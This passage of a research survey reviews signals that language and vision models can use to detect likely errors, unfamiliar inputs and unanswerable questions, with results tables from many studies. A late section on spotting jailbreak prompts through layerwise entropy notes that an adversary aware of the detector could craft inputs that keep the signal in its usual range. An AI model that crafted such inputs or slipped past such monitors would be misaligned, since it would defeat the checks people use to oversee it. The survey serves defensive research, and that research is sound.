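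*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case of temperature scaling with two outcomes, right and wrong. A model trained by reinforcement learning answered medical questions and stated its confidence in each answer, between 0.5 and 1. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed these values into the range 0.50 to 0.62, so that a stated confidence of 0.99 became 0.52. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would then withhold every answer, which is reasonable if stated confidence is such a weak guide to correctness. The scaling did not change the risk-coverage curve.

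Poorly calibrated confidence can still rank decisions well. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found them so overconfident that the best temperatures for calibrating them ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Even so, when each model kept only the half of its decisions it was most confident in, its error rate was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with a random half. An internal signal therefore has to rank decisions better than output confidence does, not just be better calibrated.

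### Semantic entropy

In free text, token probabilities measure confidence in a wording as well as in an answer. A model that is sure of a date may still divide its probability between "in 1932" and "it opened in 1932". Semantic entropy avoids this by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In the simple version that *ShED-HD* (2025) describes,

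semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If a model gives five differently worded answers, of which four mean 1932 and one means 1923, the semantic entropy is 0.50. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

The method needs five answers instead of one, plus up to 20 checks of whether one answer implies another (two for each of the ten pairs). It also misses errors that the model repeats, because the entropy is zero if all five answers contain the same misconception.

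When answers are numbers or option letters, a system can measure disagreement by comparing them directly. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with semantic entropy on 130 prompts and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 for disagreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 for semantic entropy. Similar results were to be expected, because the researchers' version of semantic entropy also grouped structured answers by exact match. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.96 on prompts with formatting rules. The 0.96 is hard to use because the researchers recorded only whether each answer followed the rule, and a system that can check this can identify the wrong answers without measuring disagreement.

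A detector can avoid most of the computation needed to measure semantic entropy by predicting it from the hidden vectors of a single pass. The developer samples several answers to each training question, labels the question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trains a small classifier to predict the label, all without an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that the prediction worked even from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Detectors trained directly on correctness did better when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but not on unseen tasks.

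Hussain and Kantarcioglu got weaker results. With Llama-3.3-70B, two detectors of this kind had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.67 on HaluBench, compared with 0.91 for a classifier trained on correctness. On the four datasets with supplied answers, the two detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.56. Those low scores are weak evidence about abstention, because semantic entropy describes how a model would answer a question and doesn't indicate which of two supplied answers is right.

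### Eleven measurements of the path through the layers

Eusebi and colleagues ran the broadest direct test against the maximum softmax probability. They treat each feed-forward update at the last token of the prompt as a step, and the sum of the steps so far as a position on a path. At each layer, they compute 11 features of the path. In the table, m is the layer's update, s is the sum of updates up to and including that layer, and S is the final sum. A cosine of −1 means two vectors point in opposite directions.

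| Feature at each layer | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Relative update size | Length of m ÷ average length of all updates |
| Cumulative path fraction | Path length so far ÷ total path length |
| Consecutive cosine | Cosine of m and the previous update |
| Curvature | 1 − consecutive cosine |
| Update-state alignment | Cosine of m and the sum before this layer |
| Direction to final | Cosine of s and S |
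| Update to final | Cosine of m and S |
| Signed final support | Same value as update to final |
| Contradictory support | Size of that cosine if it is negative, otherwise 0 |
| Orthogonal fraction | √(1 − that cosine squared) |
| Cumulative coherence | Length of s ÷ path length so far |

For example, if a two-layer network makes the updates (3, 0) and (0, 4), the path has length 7 but ends at a distance of 5 from its start, so its final coherence is 0.71. The updates are at right angles, so the curvature is 1, and their cosines with the final direction are 0.6 and 0.8.

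The 11 features contain about seven distinct quantities, since one appears under two names and three others are functions of another feature. But the detector keeps a separate value for every layer, so unlike the chain-of-embedding scores, it can distinguish a turn in an early layer from one in a late layer. Each value enters a logistic regression twice, once alone and once multiplied by the maximum softmax probability, which makes 640 inputs for a 32-layer model. A penalty on large weights sets many of the weights to zero.

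The researchers tested nine Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The five tasks covered general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), everyday inference (HellaSwag), dialogue (HaluDial) and summaries (HaluSum). Each task had 10,000 four-option questions. The researchers used 65% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

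The detector had a lower (better) AURC than the maximum softmax probability on 41 of the 45 model-task pairs. The table shows some of these pairs, with AURC in points of 0.01. The path-only version leaves out the maximum softmax probability, and the last column is for a neural network trained on the hidden vectors from every layer.

| Model and task | Maximum softmax probability | Path only | Full detector | All hidden vectors |
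|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluSum | 30.3 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HellaSwag | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CosmosQA | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On the five pairs where output confidence did worst, with an AURC above 40, the detector lowered AURC by 11.5 to 21.8 points. The largest gain was for the smallest model on MMLU. On CosmosQA, where output confidence already worked well, the results ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 0.2. This is partly because a low AURC can't fall far. For example, the detector cut the AURC of Qwen2.5-72B on HellaSwag by 60%, but this was only 2.8 points.

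AURC differences of a few tenths of a point are unreliable because the metric weights confident errors heavily. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this weighting. Among 2,000 test answers, a single error adds 0.41 points if it is the most confident answer and 0.03 if it ranks in the middle. One or two confident errors could therefore decide most of the CosmosQA comparisons, but they can't explain gains of 10 or 20 points.

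The path-only version beat the maximum softmax probability on 35 of the 45 pairs, so the path by itself carries information about errors. Six of its ten losses were on CosmosQA. Adding the output probability helped most where the path alone did badly.

Eusebi and colleagues report that the full detector matched or outperformed the hidden-vector network on 24 pairs. In their table, it was level or ahead on 10 of these and behind by less than a point on the other 14. It trailed by 1 to 2 points on six more pairs and by 2.2 to 14.5 points on the remaining 15, including all nine on HaluSum. The features therefore keep most of the useful information on some tasks but lose a great deal of it on others.

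### Answers with the same final confidence

Kim, Yoo and Oh's correlations don't show whether late settling adds information beyond the final probability. Eusebi and colleagues address that question for the path features by sorting answers into bins of similar output confidence and measuring AUROC within each bin. The detector beat the maximum softmax probability in nearly every bin on all five tasks. The output score's AUROC was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, as expected, because scores within a narrow bin differ little. The more important result is that the detector could still separate right answers from wrong ones within the bins.

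Two MMLU answers from Qwen2.5-14B illustrate this, one right and one wrong, each with a confidence of about 0.97. In the first 30% of layers, the wrong answer's path was already closely aligned with its final direction, about three standard deviations above average. The right answer's path was not. It made more of its total movement in the first half of the network, while the wrong answer made more in the second half, along an unusually straight path. In this pair, the wrong answer was the one that committed early, the opposite of what a rule based on late settling would predict.

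One pair can't establish a rule, and the fitted weights vary by task. For the same model on HaluSum, alignment with the final direction around the middle of the network predicted a right answer, and unusually large updates in the last quarter predicted an error. Eusebi and colleagues describe HaluSum errors as premature commitment followed by a late correction, but premature commitment is hard to square with mid-network alignment predicting a right answer. On CosmosQA, the strongest sign of error was sideways movement near the middle. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal will point the same way on another task, and the detector needs new labels for each model and task.

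### Trained detectors that use only the output

The maximum softmax probability uses no labels, while Eusebi and colleagues' detector learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Those labels could help the detector in ways unrelated to the model's layers. Suppose a model chooses option A too readily, so that its A answers with 0.9 confidence are right 70% of the time and its D answers with 0.8 confidence are right 85%. A detector given only the letter and the probability could learn to trust the D answers more. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) calls detectors that use only output probabilities and entropy grey-box, and those that also use hidden activations white-box. A fair test would train both kinds on the same labels, which Eusebi and colleagues didn't do.

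Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, fitted the same kind of linear classifier to 19 sets of features from five models. They used seven datasets of up to about 1,200 questions, and 80% of the answers were for training. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.572 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 |
| Ten highest probabilities from every layer | 0.765 |
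| Hidden vectors, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 |

Going from one output probability to ten raised the AUROC by 18 points, but adding the same readings from every intermediate layer raised it by only one more point. The detector in the third row, like TriLens, reads every layer through the model's output step, so this result casts some doubt on the value of layerwise readings in general. It isn't conclusive, because that detector had hundreds of inputs and often only about 800 training answers. The first row also understates how well output confidence can perform, because the researchers averaged each probability over the whole response, which in some tasks included fixed words such as "Answer:" that a model writes with near certainty.

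The hidden vectors still beat the ten output probabilities by 7.5 points. The hidden vectors also encode the question's subject and wording, so a detector may learn from them which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. That is useful for abstention, but a classifier that reads only the question could learn some of it too.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested what a model's hidden state adds to an output-only detector. Their detector uses five sources: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text or the text of the chosen option, its probabilities and agreement across samples, and the text of the prompt. A logistic regression turns each source into a score, and another combines the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a hidden vector about 70% of the way through the model, and kept everything else the same.

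They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on two cybersecurity tasks, one multiple choice and one recall. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden vector only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
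| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On recall, the hidden vector had a high AUROC by itself but added almost nothing to the output sources. The task left little room for improvement because the same invented numbers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.983. In the multiple-choice results, which are more informative, the hidden vector alone beat all the output sources combined, and adding it to them raised AUROC by 3 to 6 points.

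Even that gain depended on how much of the output the baseline used. Llama often explained its choice, but the original baseline read only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues included the full response, the output-only AUROC rose to 0.769 and the gain from the hidden vector fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). Leaving out the probabilities and the agreement across samples increased the gain, even though it made the combined detector worse. A weak output baseline can make internal signals look more valuable than they are.

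A gain of 0.039 is modest in practice. In the earlier example, a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and escalates 200, with normally distributed scores. Raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808 would increase the errors among the escalated answers from about 126 to 137 and lower the error rate among the rest from 21.8% to 20.4%. The hidden vector came from a single layer, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from the full path. Nobody has yet added Eusebi and colleagues' features to an output-only detector this strong.

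Hussain and Kantarcioglu's benchmark of 22 methods allows a rougher comparison on Llama-3.3-70B. Their output-only classifier uses summary statistics of the token probabilities, such as the minimum and variance.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, no training | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Classifier trained on log-probabilities | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on hidden vectors | 0.75 | 0.91 |

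A classifier trained on the output alone closed about half of the gap between the untrained score and the classifier trained on hidden vectors. That fraction is approximate, because either classifier could have picked up clues in the wording of these datasets' answers. Still, it suggests that when hidden-vector classifiers are compared with untrained confidence, much of the improvement attributed to the layers can come from training on the labels.

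### Signals before the answer

Internal signals have a clearer advantage before the model states an answer, when there is no answer probability to use. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with a model that passes its vectors through the same layers several times. The researchers examined the first 48 tokens of 412 responses, none of which had stated an answer by then. A detector trained on hidden vectors predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read the words of the prompt and partial response, and 0.515 for simple features of the output.

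Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the margin over the text classifier is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.21. In another comparison in the same study, hidden vectors added 0.153 to a baseline of log-probabilities, but only 0.049 once the baseline included the hidden vector from the end of the prompt. Much of the signal in the later vectors was therefore already present before the model began to respond. A system could use this early signal to escalate a hard question before generating a long answer.

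### When the output is the better signal

Adding internal signals can also make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared hidden vectors from four layers of Mistral-7B with hand-built features from outside the model, on answers based on retrieved documents. The outside features scored 0.770 to 0.833 alone and 0.748 to 0.793 with the hidden vectors added. The vectors added 16,384 numbers per example, so the combined detector could fit noise much more easily.

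The better signal for a vision-language model can depend on the model's design. In *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) asked two models whether particular objects were in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 feeds 576 image tokens directly into its language model, while InstructBLIP first compresses the image into 32 tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used attention entropy at layer 23, computed over the image and text. On InstructBLIP, attention entropy was close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5, so they used the probability of the first output token instead.

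Huang and colleagues suggest that compression makes the attention pattern less informative. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training, and comparing only two models can't separate these explanations. A developer should therefore test output confidence and internal signals on the particular model before choosing one.

Their system used the chosen signal to decide when to ask the model again with an instruction to check the image or be careful. When LLaVA-1.5 checked every question, it corrected 88 to 198 errors on each of three test sets but also turned about 90 right answers into wrong ones on each. Checking only the 5% to 7% of questions with the highest attention entropy raised the F1 score, which balances missed objects against invented ones, by 0.001 to 0.003. InstructBLIP used output confidence to select 10% to 14% of questions and gained 0.004 to 0.013. On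 LLaVA-1.5's hardest set, checking every question gave a higher F1 score than checking only selected ones (0.827 against 0.812).

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, an internal signal would need to beat a baseline that uses only the step number, as well as the agent's stated confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of up to 50 steps with four models and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat that baseline. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs, so ideally results would be reported separately for early and late steps.

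## Tests on unfamiliar, unanswerable and hostile inputs

Researchers fitted and tested most of the detectors described so far on similar questions that all had answers. A deployed system also gets inputs unlike its training data, questions with no answer, and prompts written to make it break its rules. A score that detects wrong answers may not detect any of these.

Unfamiliar inputs need separate tests because a model may handle them well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to judge whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, then gave them Yelp reviews of businesses. The classifiers did better on the Yelp reviews, probably because these were longer and contained more clues. A gate that withheld answers to all unfamiliar inputs would have blocked the reviews the classifiers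 handled best. Models also fail on familiar inputs, as every error on an ordinary test set shows.

In tests on unfamiliar inputs, AUROC measures how well a score separates those inputs from familiar ones, usually regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

### How sharply one layer maps to the next

Jelenić and colleagues propose a detector called BLOOD. Their idea is that training smooths the mapping between successive layers for the kinds of input in the training data, so that a small change in one layer's vector causes only a small change in the next. For unfamiliar inputs, the mapping should be sharper. They measure this by

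φ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂h′ᵢ / ∂hⱼ)²,

where h is the vector after one layer and h′ is the vector after the next. Each term is the squared rate at which one number in h′ changes with one number in h. The table of these rates is the Jacobian matrix, and φ is the square of its Frobenius norm.

Suppose the vectors h and h′ each contain two numbers. If a tiny increase in the first number of h changes the two numbers of h′ by 3 and 0 times as much, and a tiny increase in the second changes them by 1 and 2 times as much, then φ is 3² + 0² + 1² + 2² = 14. Real layers have too many of these rates to compute separately, so BLOOD estimates the sum of their squares from 50 pairs of random directions. It requires access to the model's weights but no training data.

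The researchers tested BLOOD on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two relatives of BERT, with eight text-classification tasks. The unfamiliar inputs came from a large general collection of sentences. Using only the last transition between layers usually worked better than averaging over all of them. These are the average AUROCs over the eight tasks:

| Score | What it requires | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
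| Maximum softmax probability | Output | 0.785 | 0.803 |
| Energy score | Output logits | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| BLOOD, last transition | Model weights | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden vectors and training data | 0.925 | 0.900 |

BLOOD beat the maximum softmax probability on 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But the energy score, which uses only the output, like the maximum softmax probability, did better than BLOOD on average with RoBERTa. The energy score is high when all the logits are low. Softmax probabilities don't show this because they depend only on the differences between logits.

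The Mahalanobis distance, another internal signal, did best. It measures how far an input's hidden vector lies from the nearest class of training examples, adjusted for how much that class's vectors vary. It beat BLOOD on 15 of the 16 combinations, so BLOOD is mainly useful to developers who have a model but not its training data.

BLOOD's advantage also depends on the task. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a patent-classification task to two categories, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 0.786 to 0.932. They suggest that training on a harder task changes the model more, which sharpens its mappings for unfamiliar text. An easier task also leaves fewer ambiguous familiar inputs, so low confidence becomes a better sign of unfamiliarity.

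Whether BLOOD detects unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum softmax probability also depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. When the researchers trained the two models on half the topics in a set of newsgroup posts and tested them on the rest, BLOOD had AUROCs of 0.616 and 0.625, below the 0.695 and 0.632 of the maximum softmax probability. On the Yelp reviews, BLOOD had the higher AUROCs, 0.627 and 0.594 against 0.543 and 0.430. The 0.430 means that ELECTRA was usually more confident on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, which makes its confidence a poor detector of unfamiliarity but matches the higher accuracy on Yelp.

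### Disagreement among a network's own exits

Another approach treats a network's early exits as separate models in an ensemble, averages their probabilities and computes the entropy of the average. Suppose one exit gives two labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Each has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69. If both exits had given (0.9, 0.1), the entropy of the average would be 0.33. Two exits that both give (0.5, 0.5) also produce 0.69, so the score combines disagreement between exits with doubt they share.

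In *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm*, Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021) applied this to recordings of brain activity from 213 patients. The network had to find stretches contaminated by chewing, eye movements or faulty electrodes. They compared an ensemble of its five exits with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with different parts randomly switched off. The exit ensemble took 1.1 times as long as the plain network, while five dropout passes took 5.2 times as long.

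Average entropy was 0.53 for the exit ensemble's wrong predictions and 0.28 for its correct ones, compared with 0.46 and 0.24 for dropout. Qendro and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a clinician, but they didn't test this. They also report no uncertainty scores for the plain network, so the experiment doesn't show that the exits add anything to its final output.

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) made that comparison with networks small enough for microcontrollers. Accurate early exits need extra layers, which take up memory, so the method uses the exits only during training. It repeatedly copies weights from each exit into a matching head at the end of the network, then discards the exits and averages the heads. The table gives AUROCs for networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The tests of detecting wrong answers included corrupted images, and the unfamiliar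 images were house numbers shown to the photograph classifier.

| Method | Wrong answers, digits | Wrong answers, photographs | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Separately trained networks | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| G-ODIN | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exits helped a lot with digits but added only one or two points with photographs. G-ODIN, which was built to detect unfamiliar inputs, did best at that, with a score of 0.95, but was worst at finding wrong answers. The plain network's own confidence was a better error detector.

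Ghanathe and Wilton also tested whether a fall in average confidence over the last 100 predictions could reveal a fall in accuracy. On corrupted digits, the exit ensemble and QUTE both had an AUPRC of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the plain network and 0.48 for G-ODIN.

The researchers suggest that smaller networks are less overconfident on corrupted images, and that an early exit is in effect a smaller network. In one comparison, a network with four blocks of layers was right on 89% of clean photographs and 25% of corrupted ones, with a calibration error of 0.43 on the corrupted set. A two-block version was right on 21% of the corrupted photographs, but its calibration error was lower, at 0.25. This advantage may not carry over to larger networks. When the researchers tried one, the exit ensemble became overconfident on severely corrupted images.

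### Passing on only the borderline cases

An ordinary cascade runs a small model first and passes every low-confidence input to a larger one. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this wastes computation when the decision is whether to accept or reject an answer. If the gate accepts answers with a confidence above 0.70, it will almost certainly reject one at 0.20 even after the larger model runs. The larger model could change the decision for an answer at 0.68 or 0.72.

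Their cascade therefore passes on only inputs in a window around the threshold. In most of their experiments, the window contained the 10% of inputs just below the threshold and the 10% just above it. The second model was another network of the same design, and the system averaged the two outputs. With a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the results were:

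| System | Coverage at 5% selective risk | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 |
| Two networks on every image | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 |
| Window-based cascade | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 |

The cascade got 85% of the gain in coverage with 20% more computation than one network. It used the maximum softmax probability, but the window works with any score. Xia and Bouganis also applied the window between the exits of a single network. The benefit exists only near the chosen threshold, so AURC, which averages over all thresholds, measures it poorly.

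The researchers tested the cascade separately on rejecting errors, rejecting unfamiliar images, and rejecting both at once. In the unfamiliar-image tests, half of the images belonged to none of the network's categories. Many of these images scored inside the window that triggers the second network, so it ran more often than planned. If the second stage is a human reviewer, the review queue could therefore grow when the inputs change. The researchers reset the window using the scores of recent inputs, which requires no labels. This restored the reduction in computation, but review capacity still has to allow for the period before the reset.

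### Whether the question has an answer

A question can be unanswerable even if the model recognises every word in it. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one signal can identify both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each on up to 150 answerable and up to 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark.

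For each model, Wagner trained simple classifiers on two kinds of features. The output features were the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy of its first token. The internal features were the hidden vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROCs were:

| Features and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
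| Output, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Hidden vector, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Output, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden vector, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The hidden vectors of the larger models carry information about both whether an answer is right and whether the question is answerable, but one score doesn't capture both. On Gemma, standardised output confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions, and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so it couldn't separate the last two groups. The answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

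The classifier's labels might have caused this, since they grouped right and wrong answers together. Wagner therefore retrained it without wrong answers. The new version still scored wrong answers much like right ones, and separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

However, the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate what the models represent, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from its answerable ones. A classifier that read only the words of the question had an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the word-based classifier scored 0.59, and trained output features scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Classifiers fitted to the hidden vectors scored between 0.69 and 0.73, and a simpler score based on the difference between the two groups'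 average vectors reached 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the model directly whether the question was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67.

Some of the internal signal carried over between benchmarks. The classifiers trained on SelfAware scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE. Output confidence can also be a useful guide to answerability. It scored 0.90 with Gemma on questions about invented countries, because the model was less confident when the names were unfamiliar.

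A signal of about 0.7 was still good enough to improve the model's behaviour. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When he gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the hidden-vector classifier scored as most suspicious, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. If a quarter of the questions had false premises, as in CREPE as a whole, the share would rise from 30% to 50%. A justified challenge could still contain a wrong correction.

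Wagner also tested a gate that lets the model answer only if the answerability score and output confidence each pass a threshold. Under the same limits on wrong and unanswerable cases, this gate kept 12 of Llama's 16 right answers, while a gate that used confidence alone kept 5. A single score trained on both signals kept 13. The test supports using both signals, but 16 right answers are too few to show how best to combine them. Separate scores also let a system escalate hard questions and return questions with false premises to the user.

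### Detectors fitted on one task and used on another

The weights of a linear detector define a direction, and the score is how far an answer's hidden vector extends in that direction. If one direction separated right answers from wrong ones on every task, a developer could fit a detector once and use it for all of them.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this on three models' own answers to seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Detectors fitted on one set of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on others, but detectors transferred poorly to or from biology and mathematics. For most pairs of datasets, the cosine similarity between the two detectors' directions was below 0.5. Transfer was better between datasets whose directions were more similar (correlation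 0.59).

"Orthogonal" means at right angles, which overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size of one model's vectors, would typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The detectors may therefore share something, though often too little to be useful.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation between subjects. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's hidden vectors for right and wrong supplied answers to 50 questions. In two small models, the directions for science questions, biology exams and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15, but in a third model they partly aligned. The direction from science questions helped on related exam subjects but not on misconceptions.

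Training on a mixture of tasks helps only if the mixture is broad enough. When Azizian and colleagues trained a detector on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than one trained on the seventh. A neural network with 16 specialised parts did no better. But a single linear detector trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as detectors trained separately on each one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports this with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A detector trained on all of the study's datasets did well on each of them, and detectors trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four. Detectors trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on all five. A general direction may therefore exist, but finding it requires the right kinds of training data.

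A detector can do worse than chance on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes detectors trained on TruthfulQA that had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, where chance is 0.5. A gate using the worst of these would mostly withhold right answers. Refitting on HaluEval gave an AUROC of 0.99, so the information was there but in a different direction.

Negation can have the same effect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), detectors trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 classified similar statements almost perfectly but their negated versions almost exactly backwards. Detectors at middle layers handled both. A developer therefore can't use high accuracy on familiar data to determine which layer's detector will transfer.

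Successful transfer depends on more than similar wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published detectors with classifiers that saw only the text. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the detectors classified negated statements about Spanish translations with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99, while the text classifier scored 0.50. However, the test used short, supplied statements rather than a model's own answers.

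If a detector is fitted only once, its measured AUROC applies only to similar tasks. A stricter threshold excludes many right answers along with the wrong ones. On unseen tasks, Azizian and colleagues' most cautious rule endorsed 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of right ones. It may be better to detect when the task has changed. In their data, hidden vectors clustered more clearly by task than by correctness, so a system could escalate inputs that lie far from every task in the detector's training data. They didn't test this, but it would use the same kind of distance that worked well in the BLOOD comparison.

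### Entropy patterns under jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model violate its safety rules. The model's answer might be accurate, so the reason to withhold it is safety rather than likely error. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) examined whether layerwise entropy can identify such prompts before the model answers.

They used the logit lens on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and computed the entropy after each token of the prompt at eight layers. Instead of following entropy from layer to layer, they followed it from token to token within one layer. One measure of the trend is Kendall's τ:

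τ = (pairs of positions where entropy rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs.

If the entropies at four positions are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, it rises in one pair and falls in five, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. In Llama and Qwen, entropy tended to fall more consistently over harmful prompts than over harmless ones. In Gemma it tended to rise, so the researchers set the direction separately for each model. Kendall's τ gave these average AUROCs:

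| Model | About 69% of the way through | Final layer | About 69%, against harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.320 |

A simpler measure, the share of steps on which entropy moved in the expected direction, reached 0.941 on Llama and Qwen but only 0.759 on Gemma. Intermediate layers clearly outperformed the final layer on Gemma, but only barely on Qwen.

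The last column compares harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them in style. All three AUROCs are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built and not whether it is harmful. A system that escalated on this signal would therefore send reviewers many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. The researchers didn't compare the signal with simple features such as prompt length or vocabulary, which might explain much of its success. They also didn't check whether the prompts actually made the models misbehave.

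An adversary who knows how a system computes an internal signal can, in principle, look for inputs that achieve their aim while keeping the signal in its usual range. Combining several signals may make this harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Nikolenko and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Results on prompts whose writers didn't know about the detector probably overstate how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

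### Changes the signals have survived

The evidence that confidence signals keep working is strongest for modest changes. Detectors that summarise the layers, such as TriLens and the layer maps of Badash and colleagues, keep some of their ability to rank answers when the questions come from a similar dataset. The layer maps also keep some of it after quantization. Exit ensembles have continued to work on corrupted images in small networks. Answerability signals transferred from one benchmark to real questions with false premises, but with an AUROC of at most 0.70.

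No signal here has remained reliable when applied to a very different kind of task, and none has been tested against an adversary who knew about it. Even if a signal still ranks answers well on new inputs, the old threshold may no longer be suitable, and an error guarantee based on earlier data no longer automatically holds.

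## Conformal methods and the guarantees they give

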